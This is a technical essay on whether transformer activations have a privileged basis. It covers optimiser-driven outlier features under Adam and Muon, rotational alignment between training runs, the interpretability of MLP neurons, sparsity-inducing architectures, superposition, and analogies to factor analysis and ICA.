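Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights a short distance against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Adam adjusts the distance separately for each weight. It keeps a running average m of that weight's gradient and another, v, of the squared gradient, and moves the weight in proportion to m/√v. On the first step, after Adam's standard corrections, m is the gradient g and v is g². The ratio is then +1 or −1, so every weight moves the same distance, and the sign of its gradient determines the direction.

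If a model with two weights has a gradient of (4, 3), the 53-degree rotation from the French-and-formal example changes the gradient's coordinates to (4.8, −1.4). The table leaves out the update's learning rate and minus sign.

| | SGD | Adam, first step |
|---|---|---|
| Step in the original coordinates | (4, 3) | (1, 1) |
| Step in the rotated coordinates | (4.8, −1.4) | (1, −1) |
| The second step, rotated back | (4, 3) | (1.4, 0.2) |

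SGD takes the same step in both cases. Adam's step is at 45 degrees to the first axis in one case and about 8 degrees in the other, although the loss is the same. SGD is rotation-equivariant, meaning that rotating the starting point only rotates everything that follows, but Adam is not.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, attributes the failure to the squaring of individual coordinates, because squaring and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring. Adam is still equivariant when the coordinates are reordered or their signs are flipped. The problem can be fixed by averaging the squared gradients over all the weights and dividing by one shared number. In the example, the average is 12.5 in both coordinate systems.

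SGD should not produce special coordinates because it is equivariant under rotation. If neither the architecture nor the random starting weights favour any direction, every rotated version of a trained model is as likely an outcome as the original. This argument doesn't hold for Adam, which removes the reason to expect ordinary coordinates but doesn't explain how a coordinate grows to 20 times the size of the others. The details of that process are still unclear.

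Singh also showed that Adam's dependence on the axes can change what a network learns. He trained pairs of small transformers on modular addition, starting each pair from weights that differed only by a rotation of the queries and keys inside each attention head. The two networks computed the same function at first and saw the same data in the same order. With SGD they kept computing the same function, apart from rounding error. With Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end the product W_QᵀW_K differed between them by 56%. The choice of basis inside a head does not affect this product, so the two networks had learned different computations.

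### Training without Adam

A 12-million-parameter model trained with Adam on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, reached an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of over 100. When the same model was trained using SGD with momentum, its excess kurtosis stayed near 0 throughout training, although it took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

Adam and SGD differ in more than their treatment of axes, so this comparison alone can't show that the axes are responsible. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled test on a 130-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Their optimiser, OrthoAdam, applies a fixed random rotation to each gradient, uses Adam's scaling in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back. It still scales each coordinate separately, as Adam does, but along axes unrelated to the stream's coordinates.

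Most of their models also used a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing. In the table, lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better.

| Optimiser | Normalisation gains | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One shared | Modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | One shared | Modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times longer | One shared | Modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
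| SGD without momentum, 8 times longer | One shared | Modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | One shared | Modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | Modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | One shared | Standard | 323.0 | 27.3 |

The first and fifth rows are strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers by scaling each coordinate separately. The two models predict text about equally well, but only the one trained with ordinary Adam has outliers. RMSProp, which also scales each coordinate separately, produces them too.

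The last two rows show that Adam's axes are not the only source of outliers. Gains for individual coordinates bring the outliers back, which makes sense because they act directly on the stream's axes. The effect of the standard softmax is harder to explain, because the softmax acts on attention scores, not on the stream's coordinates. In longer runs with OrthoAdam and the standard softmax, most of the effect was at the first token, where the kurtosis was 446. At later tokens it was about 20, compared with 142 under ordinary Adam.

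Outliers don't require gains either. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) trained models with Adam and found outliers under every type of normalisation they tried, including one with no trainable gains. Outliers were much weaker with the optimisers SOAP and Shampoo, which rescale gradients along directions other than the coordinate axes.

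Adam's performance still depends on the basis. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers less well after random rotations of the space of all weights, though some structured rotations did no harm or even helped. The damage probably depends on which weights a rotation mixes together, since OrthoAdam and the rotations of Elhage and colleagues caused little or no damage.

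### Muon

Muon is a newer optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole. It takes a running average of the gradient, which has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and Σ contains their strengths. Muon then replaces this average with UVᵀ, which gives all the directions equal strength.

This update is rotation-equivariant. Suppose a matrix W reads from the residual stream and has gradient UΣVᵀ. If we rotate the stream by Q, W becomes WQᵀ and its gradient becomes UΣVᵀQᵀ = UΣ(QV)ᵀ. Muon turns this into U(QV)ᵀ = (UVᵀ)Qᵀ, which is the original update rotated in the same way as W. For the gradient (4, 3), treated as a matrix with one row, the update is (0.8, 0.6). In the rotated coordinates it is (0.96, −0.28), which rotates back to (0.8, 0.6).

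We might therefore expect models trained with Muon to have no outliers. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, using 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon throughout | 361.35 |
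| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings, plus two changes to the architecture | 0.04 |

Replacing Adam in the hidden layers alone made little difference. The embeddings write directly into the stream, so training them with Adam can still single out some coordinates. Even with Muon throughout, the model had a separate normalisation gain for each coordinate. The full recipe replaced these gains with a single one. It also added a trainable matrix between the embeddings and the stream, and another before the output, to spread any large values over many coordinates. The model stayed free of outliers when Park and colleagues extended training to a trillion tokens.

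*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out that we still need to separate Muon's contribution from that of the architectural changes. Park and colleagues' comparison has no model that combines Adam with both changes. Kaul and colleagues' experiments partly fill this gap, since Adam produced outliers there even with a single gain.

The second row of the table matters most for current models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models trained with Muon, and *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2 used a variant of it. Developers who use Muon usually still train the embeddings with Adam, so we shouldn't assume that a model has an ordinary-looking residual stream just because its developers used Muon. Switching optimisers only for fine-tuning seems to have even less effect. *Advancing Model Refinement*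 (2026) reports small differences in kurtosis that varied between tasks.

### What the outliers do

There is good evidence that at least some very large activations have a function, although *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes a continuing debate about whether they are artefacts. If outliers were only a side effect of the optimiser, removing them should be harmless.

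Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found fixed coordinates with large values at most token positions in four recent models, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3. They argue that these coordinates control the scale of the others. Because RMSNorm rescales the whole vector to a standard size, one large coordinate makes all the others smaller. In a 1,280-dimensional stream whose other coordinates have a typical size of 1, a value of 20 shrinks the rest by 13%, and a value of 100 shrinks them by 66%. The outlier contributes little to the next layer because RMSNorm multiplies it by a tiny gain, 0.006 in one of their examples, compared with an average of about 1.

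They also trained 2-billion-parameter models with capped activations. With a cap of 100 or lower, training broke down, and with a cap of 1,000 the final loss was slightly worse. But when they added an explicit gate for rescaling activations, the outliers shrank and performance improved slightly, so the outliers apparently matter mainly because they rescale activations.

RMSNorm rescales a vector according to its length alone, so a large component in *any* fixed direction would rescale the rest just as well. The optimiser and the gains can explain why the component lies along a coordinate. With separate gains, for example, a network can suppress a large coordinate by changing one number, whereas suppressing a diagonal direction means adjusting the next weight matrix. The large component can therefore be useful even though the particular coordinate it lies along is an accident of training.

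If someone rotates the trained model, the outlier no longer lies on a coordinate axis, but one direction still has unusually large values, and we can find it by recording the activations. The rest of the stream may have no such distinctive directions. Even if we fixed 60 outlier coordinates in the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, rotations of the other 1,220 dimensions would have about 744,000 free parameters, or 91% of the number for all 1,280 dimensions.

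### Comparing separately trained models

Adam might line up ordinary features with coordinates too, without making those coordinates unusually large. If so, the coordinates from two training runs should be similar after we reorder them and flip some signs, since those are the changes of axes that don't affect Adam.

McCann (2026) offers some evidence against this in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. He compared small transformers trained to track nested brackets, and then nine versions of Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model, trained from different random seeds. He first trained an SAE on one model and applied it to another. He scored the reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. Across the layers of Pythia-70m, the average scores ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, and most were negative.

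McCann then looked for a rotation that would line up the two models. He ran both on the same text and recorded their activations as matrices A and B, with one row per token and the average subtracted. The orthogonal Procrustes method finds the rotation R that makes BR as close as possible to A. The exact solution is R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of BᵀA. Muon applies the same operation to a gradient. After this rotation, the borrowed SAE scored between 0.85 and 0.99 on Pythia-70m.

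The fitted rotations looked almost random. By a standard measure, their distance from no rotation averaged 31.99, compared with about 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. The best reordering of the coordinates reduced this distance by only about 7%, which is what we would expect by chance. If the two sets of coordinates had matched except for their order and random sign flips, the best reordering would have reduced it by about 29%.

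This is roughly what we would expect if the orientation of most of the stream differs from run to run. It is also compatible with Adam's outliers, because a few special coordinates would barely affect a test that pools 512 dimensions. The test is imperfect for the other dimensions too, because activations vary very little in some directions, and the data hardly constrain the fitted rotation there.

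The evidence doesn't support McCann's stronger conclusion that the models compute the same function in rotated coordinates. Separately trained models make somewhat different predictions, so no rotation can turn one exactly into the other. McCann could not match the weights even among the bracket models, whose behaviour was nearly identical. After the best alignment he found, the worst-matching weight matrix still had a mean squared difference of at least 0.26, far above his threshold of 0.001 for a match. The effects of disabling corresponding parts also agreed only moderately, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.69. A Procrustes fit measures how similar two sets of activations are, but it doesn't establish an exact symmetry like those of a single network.

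The good SAE scores may also show little more than that the rotation aligned the overall shape of the two clouds of activations. On the bracket model, the SAE scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and only slightly higher, between 0.98 and 0.99, on the rotated activations.

Individual features are a harder test. On Pythia-70m, McCann checked whether each feature was active on the same tokens in both models. The average correlation was below 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Despite this improvement, a label written for a feature in one model would often be wrong in the other. Even SAEs trained on the same model differ in many of their features, so rotation may not explain all of the mismatch.

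One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the others. When he trained a separate SAE on each Pythia model, at least 99% of features in the middle layers had a close match in the other SAE without any rotation, and the average best cosine similarity was above 0.9. If the two streams differed by a random rotation, the best match among a few thousand features should have a similarity of only about 0.2. McCann explains that the directions the SAEs write agree while the directions they read have rotated, but a rotation of the stream would rotate both. The matches could be an artefact, for example if the SAEs started from the same random dictionary and changed little during training.

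The claim about steering vectors is even weaker. McCann claims in his abstract that the rotation transfers them between models, but in his experiments he moved the vectors without rotating them. In the bracket models, which shared their input and output weights, one of three vectors worked equally well in both. In the Pythia-70m models, which shared no weights, all three changed the second model's output between 1.8 and 10 times as much as the first's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but he measured only the size of the change, so we can't tell whether the effect reversed or the vectors disrupted the model. Rotating the vectors first is a sensible proposal that still needs testing.

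Directions can also move within a single training run. An SAE trained on Pythia-70m at step 3,000 scored −0.86 on the same model at step 143,000, and a fitted rotation raised the score to 0.73. This result covers one pair of checkpoints at one layer, but it suggests that a monitor built on an early checkpoint needs at least realignment before it is used on a later one.

### Directions tied to the prediction

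In August 2026, Guda proposed a different kind of privilege, based on what the model is about to output. For each prompt, Guda removes the unembedding direction of the model's predicted token from the activations. The directions in which the remainder varies most across prompts form a small group called D. The next few form S, and the rest form F.

Guda then scrambled each group by applying a fixed random rotation inside it at every step of text generation. In ten models, scrambling D changed the first token for 64% of prompts. On average, the text first changed about five or six tokens in after scrambling S, and about 23 tokens in after scrambling twelve random directions.

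These results show that a few high-variance directions strongly affect the output, but it is less clear that the predicted token has much to do with this effect. The token's direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation. Guda considers this striking, but in a space of 4,096 dimensions a random direction would typically be more than 89 degrees from any given axis. Removing one nearly perpendicular direction should barely change the main axes, so D is probably close to what an ordinary analysis of variance would find. Guda reports that the arrangement of activations looks different when anchored to the prediction, but acknowledges that the experiment should be repeated with other tokens as anchors. The random directions are also a weak control, because they presumably carry much less variation than D.

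Guda accepts that in principle we can rotate the stream and the weights together, but writes that this is "not the way trained models work". That is wrong if it means that rotating a trained model changes its function. Once we fold in the normalisation gains, rotating it leaves the function unchanged, as a test by Elhage and colleagues confirmed. Training can give some coordinates unusual statistics, and these reflect how the model came to be written in those coordinates.

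Guda's measurements are compatible with free rotation. Like the token directions, D, S and F rotate with the stream, so every angle between them stays the same. These regions of the stream are defined by their relation to the model's predictions and to a chosen set of prompts. Guda describes the boundaries between them as cuts through a continuum, and the method does not assign a meaning to any individual axis inside them.

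## Where the architecture does privilege neurons, are neurons the right parts?

MLP neurons are the largest part of a transformer where the design rules out free rotation, so it makes sense to ask what a particular neuron does. For years, though, most researchers expected a messy answer. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron the most natural computational unit of a network, but not a natural unit for human understanding. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in the small model from that work scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project of the same year counted at most about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable.

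Several groups challenged this view in 2026. Their results bear on two separate questions, whether neurons are meaningful and whether they are better parts than the axes of some other basis.

### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small set of units that is enough to produce a behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit that makes Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". They measured m, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. They ranked units by estimated effect on m, kept the top ones, and held the others at their average values.

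faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no units) ÷ (m of the full model − m with no units)

Suppose m is 5 for the full model, 1 with every unit held at its average, and 4.8 with only the circuit working. The faithfulness is then 3.8/4 = 0.95. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula with the circuit disabled and everything else working. It should be near 0. A higher value means that some units outside the circuit can also perform the task.

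About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures, so the neuron circuits were about as small as circuits built from SAE features. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and a neuron that appears in a circuit at two token positions counts twice toward the 200.

Earlier studies had found neurons much worse than SAE features, and Arora and colleagues trace the difference to two choices. Those studies used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the layer's last matrix has mixed the neurons together and written the result in the residual stream's basis. Circuits made of actual neurons were about 100 times smaller. Estimating each unit's effect with RelP instead of the usual method closed the remaining gap. RelP treats the nonlinearities as fixed multipliers and needs only one backward pass. With the older method, SAE features kept a modest lead, so the tie depends partly on the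 estimation method.

The attention layers kept running in these neuron experiments, and they are largely responsible for carrying "plural" from the subject to the verb. Verb agreement is also a simple task, but the team found neurons for intermediate steps in a harder one, where the model must go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Changing the small group of neurons that represented the state changed the answer.

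### What single neurons do

Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two poles with one job each. The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

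Cammarata thinks that many of a neuron's apparently unrelated responses grow out of one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might conclude that the network had put two unrelated features in one neuron to save space.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early evidence for superposition, with newer architectural improvements but the same size and data. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. When Cammarata made the network smaller, its neurons came to cover broader categories, such as cars in general, rather than several unrelated ones. This is good evidence that superposition was the wrong explanation for that model's hard-to-interpret neurons,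 but weaker evidence about language models, which have far more to represent.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Cammarata's Goodfire colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others tested neurons more systematically in a language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

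The paper then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped the results into "modes", or distinct roles. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the paper accepts that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they do several unrelated things.

AI agents also experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each. A second model used the descriptions in three tests:

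| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages where the neuron fires from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Predict the neuron's strong activations token by token, and put the predictions in place of the real values | Repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron |
| Write new text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than anywhere in a 10-billion-token corpus |

The first test is fairly easy, since knowing the general topic may be enough to beat random text. The second is much harder because the predictions must have the right values at the right tokens and work inside the model. The third guards against descriptions that only fit the examples an agent has already seen.

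All three tests favour strong activations, where neurons are easiest to describe. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that the results may depend on the texts used, and suggests testing gibberish, jailbreak prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. Those unusual inputs matter most to anyone building a safety monitor.

The sparsity result also looks less impressive in some other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total.

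| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In the Qwen model that Goodfire tested, one shared expert processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. When inneratom-ai included that expert in the count, the share of active neurons kept by Tigges and colleagues' rule rose from about 8% to 18%. Expert neurons may also look selective partly because of the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective as the router's grouping did.

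Individual neurons could still be meaningful given these figures. A larger model may use more neurons because it takes more considerations into account. But even if they are meaningful, 286,000 clear one-line descriptions would not make a readable explanation of why a model chose one word.

Shone and Dunlap studied neurons by their outputs. A neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so its contribution always lies along the same line, whatever makes it fire. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one neuron helps the model name both John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and the John who wrote one of the Gospels. Judged by its output, the neuron does one thing, even though these two inputs have little in common and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name.

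Their figure of about 1% or less applies to neurons that contribute two unrelated concepts *at once*. It doesn't rule out neurons that contribute one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another. The figure also depends on the Jacobian lens, which translates a direction in the stream into the words it tends to promote later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) explain that the lens averages the model's responses over many token positions, some of which add a lot of noise. A noisy reading could hide a second concept or suggest one that isn't there.

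A companion study by Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons as tools for detecting harmful text and steering models. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. These are respectable results for parts that need no training, though neurons could achieve them without being the best possible parts.

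### Would a rotated basis do as well?

A high score for neurons doesn't justify the choice of basis unless a rotated basis scores lower. Any direction in activation space has texts on which its value is highest, and an agent can describe those texts. If a few neurons fire very strongly, a random direction may even share some of their meaning, because its largest values will often come from whichever of those neurons is firing. So a random direction could score quite well on a test that uses only its strongest activations.

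Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of neurons' roles, but the 2.9%, 95% and 73% figures are for neurons only. A matching control for the ablation test would rotate the vector h of neuron activations to Rh, set the smallest 92.2% of the new coordinates to zero, rotate back, and let the model continue. Without the zeroing step, the two rotations cancel, so any damage comes from zeroing along different axes.

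After a random rotation, the coordinates would be almost Gaussian, as in the kurtosis test. The largest 7.8% of a set of Gaussian values hold about 38% of the total squared length, so the control would discard about 62% of it, whatever the original vector looked like. A vector with a few dominant neurons would lose much less of its squared length in its own basis. Squared length isn't the same as loss, since some large activations may do little, but it would be surprising if the rotated model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

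The closest comparison to this control with a clear result comes from Arora and colleagues, who found a 100-fold gap between neurons and the coordinates of the MLP's output. They suggest that neurons do better because the nonlinearity privileges their basis. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rotation, because the matrix that maps neurons to the output also reduces 14,336 numbers to 4,096, which may explain part of the gap.

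Beating a random rotation would show only that neurons are better than a typical basis, and some carefully chosen basis could be better still. The comparison with SAEs is more useful because an SAE searches for good directions, and on verb agreement it found none that gave clearly smaller circuits than neurons.

### Do separate training runs find the same neurons?

Even if neurons are meaningful and better than their rotated versions, a second training run might produce a different set that is just as good. Brown and colleagues found that matched neurons from two trained image networks were usually less correlated than those from two untrained ones. They also widened one network by up to 32 times, because two runs should contain the same neurons in the limit of infinite width, but the correlation hardly changed.

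Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, came to a more favourable conclusion. They compared image networks by matching neurons whose responses to the same images were similar. For networks of equal size, their score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching. For unequal sizes, they let a neuron divide its match among several partners. If network X has N neurons and network Y has M, the score is

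s(X, Y) = the largest possible value of Σ Pᵢⱼ × correlation(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the weight of the match between neuron i and neuron j. The weights are never negative, those for each neuron in X add up to 1/N, and those for each neuron in Y add up to 1/M.

They then chose a random rotation Q and applied its fractional power Q^α to one network's activations, moving from the network's own axes at α = 0 to random ones at α = 1. The score fell steadily as α rose, in both early and late layers. It also fell when the two networks had different architectures or had learned from different sets of images. The original axes of two networks therefore match better than chance.

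The two studies are compatible because they use different baselines. Khosla and Williams compared trained neurons with rotated versions of themselves, whereas Brown and colleagues compared them with neurons from untrained networks. Trained networks can tend towards the same axes and still differ in most of their individual neurons. Sparsity may also explain part of the drop under rotation. Rotation turns sparse responses into dense ones, so two sets of neurons could match better before rotation just because both are sparse.

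Agreement between runs isn't evidence of meaning either. Khosla and Williams point out that most hidden units in such networks have no obvious meaning, although the networks need them to perform well.

Brown and colleagues also found a simple way to make neurons match more closely across training runs. They trained one network, copied its first few blocks into a second, froze them, and trained the rest of the second network from a new random start. Two frozen blocks were enough to make the later neurons of the two networks correlate much more strongly, in both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. For the convolutional networks, attaching the top of one to the bottom of the other, with no translation layer between them, also produced fewer errors than it did without the frozen blocks. Both designs have residual connections, so the frozen blocks probably fix the coordinates in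 which all later layers have to read and write.

Models fine-tuned from the same trained model all start with its weights. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of several fine-tuned language models with the same neuron in the original model and found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into a model. A neuron's label can therefore remain useful across fine-tuned versions of one model, but there is much less reason to expect it to apply to a model trained from scratch.

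### Building a basis in

If ordinary training leaves neurons messy, designers can change the architecture to favour cleaner ones. A 2022 paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described MLP layers as a major obstacle to understanding large models and proposed an activation function called SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's input by its share of a softmax over the whole layer:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

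The softmax makes neurons compete. Take a layer of eight neurons and two inputs of length 4, one concentrated on a single neuron and the other spread evenly over four. They are rotated versions of each other, but SoLU treats them very differently:

| Input | Output | Length of output |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (3.55, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 3.55 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.44, 0.44, 0.44, 0.44, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.88 |

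Training a network with this function favors giving each feature its own neuron. But SoLU alone badly hurt performance, so its designers had to add a LayerNorm after it. LayerNorm rescales both outputs in the table to the same length, which lets the network use spread-out features again. The network apparently performs worse without some of these features, which SoLU was meant to remove.

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, from 2025, constrain the weights instead. Training forces most weights to be exactly zero, so each unit has only a few connections and the circuits are small. This constraint singles out axes because rotation mixes coordinates, and a mixture that includes a nonzero weight is almost never zero. A row with four nonzero weights out of 4,096 would normally have all 4,096 nonzero after a random rotation. Rotation doesn't change the sum of squared weights, so ordinary weight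 decay can't favor one set of axes over another.

If the constraint also covers the matrices that read from and write to the residual stream, it gives the stream a privileged basis too, which no activation function in the MLP can do. But it may not pick a single one. In the French-and-formal network, the original version has six nonzero weights and the version rotated by 53 degrees has eight. A rotation of 45 degrees also gives six:

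RW₁ = [1.41, 0.71; −1.41, 0.71]  
W₂R⁻¹ = [1.41, 0; 0, −1.41]

The zeros have moved from the first layer to the second. In one version the hidden units compute "French" and "formal", and in the other they compute two mixtures that feed directly into the two outputs. Counting nonzero weights rules out almost every rotation, but it doesn't distinguish between these two versions.

### Superposition and the space between neurons

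The oldest objection to neurons is superposition. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still start from this objection in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, writing that each neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on context.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the compression happens in the residual stream, where it is much more necessary, and not in the neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, which is 112 neurons for each dimension. Their output directions can't all be perpendicular, but nothing forces a single neuron to represent more than one feature.

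Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64, so if 100 other features are active, reading one feature picks up an error of about 10/64, or 16% of a feature's size. A neuron's threshold can filter out errors this small. But if the neurons were in superposition as well, each layer would add to the noise it received. The network could use some of its capacity to correct the errors, but Linsefors doubts this would be worthwhile.

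Linsefors's last reason is that VPD, a parameter decomposition method, finds fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. This evidence is only as reliable as VPD, and another method might give a different count. The whole argument is about well-trained networks near their full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* examines a toy model that appeared to calculate 100 separate ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, which seemed to show that neurons can compute in superposition. The paper traced the model's advantage to an accident in the training task, which mixed the inputs together in the target answers. The advantage vanished when the mixing was removed. This rules out one example, but it doesn't show that large models never compute in superposition.

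Many neurons can also represent something together without superposition. A note on distributed representations on the Transformer Circuits Thread distinguishes superposition from composition, in which a network represents something by combining several features that each have their own meaning, and from a rotation of the axes. Facts in language models look like composition. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. In such a case each neuron is a sensible part, but the group as a whole represents the fact, so a method that only labels neurons one at a time would miss it.

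The connections between neurons are a harder problem. The direct effect of one neuron on a later one depends on the dot product of the direction the first writes and the direction the second reads. Rotating the stream leaves this number unchanged, so we can describe how neurons affect each other through the stream without choosing axes for it. But Llama 3.1 8B has about 102 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, and only about 3.8 billion weights to set their output and gate directions, so training can't set each connection separately. Many connections are by-products of others, and Turner and colleagues call those that are useless or harmful to the model "interference weights". They note that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. A large connection between two neurons may therefore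 do nothing useful in the model, even if the role of each neuron is clear.

Neurons also cover only part of the network. The MLP layers hold about 70% of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B, and most of the rest belong to attention layers and token embeddings. When an attention head copies information from one token to another, the information passes through a value space where any invertible change of basis can be absorbed into the weights. We can identify the neurons that wrote the information and those that later read it, but the head itself has no neurons.

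## Can the statistics of the data fix a basis that the network leaves free?

In the residual stream and in an attention head's value space, the network's computation gives us no reason to prefer one set of axes. But activations on real text are distributed unevenly in these spaces, so some directions may stand out, and the data might then determine a basis that the architecture doesn't. Statisticians studied this problem long before it came up in neural networks.

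### Rotation in factor analysis

Factor analysis tries to explain the correlations between many measurements with a few hidden factors. Suppose pupils' marks depend on two uncorrelated abilities, verbal and mathematical. The weight that a test gives to a factor is called a loading. Turning the two factors by 45 degrees gives a second set of loadings:

| Test | Verbal | Mathematical | General ability | Leaning towards maths |
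|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Physics | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0 |

To predict the correlation between two tests, we multiply their loadings on each factor and add the products. For reading and physics, the first pair of factors gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.48. The second gives 0.57 × 0.85 − 0.57 × 0, which is also 0.48, and the predictions for the other pairs of tests also agree. Testing more pupils therefore can't settle whether they have verbal and mathematical ability or general ability and a leaning. Researchers usually pick a rotation that brings many loadings close to zero, but this preference is a convention about what makes a good explanation.

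### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses the information about a distribution that correlations don't capture. It assumes that the hidden sources are statistically independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. ICA typically starts by rescaling the data so that every direction has the same variance. This leaves only a rotation unknown, and ICA looks for the one that makes the coordinates independent.

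Two independent sources, each uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, have variance 1 and together fill a square. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₂ − s₁)/√2. These are still uncorrelated, so factor analysis can't distinguish them from the original sources. But they are no longer independent, because when the first coordinate reaches its maximum of 2.45, both sources must be at their own maximum, so the second coordinate must be 0.

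Kurtosis can detect the right angle. Here it describes the values along one direction over many inputs, whereas Elhage and colleagues measured it over the coordinates of a single activation vector. For two independent sources with equal variance and excess kurtosis κ₁ and κ₂, the excess kurtosis along a direction at angle θ is

κ(θ) = κ₁ cos⁴θ + κ₂ sin⁴θ

| Both sources are | Along an axis | At 30 degrees | At 45 degrees |
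|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −1.2 | −0.75 | −0.6 |
| Zero on 90% of inputs, otherwise +1 or −1 | 7 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the kurtosis is furthest from zero along the true axes. In the third row, it is zero in every direction, and no other statistic could identify the axes either, because the joint density of two independent Gaussians with equal variance depends only on s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the centre. ICA can still find the axes if only one source is Gaussian. If the other source is uniform, the kurtosis is −1.2 cos⁴θ, which is furthest from zero along the uniform source's axis, and the Gaussian source's axis must be at right angles to it. With several Gaussian sources, ICA can find the space they span but not the individual axes within it.

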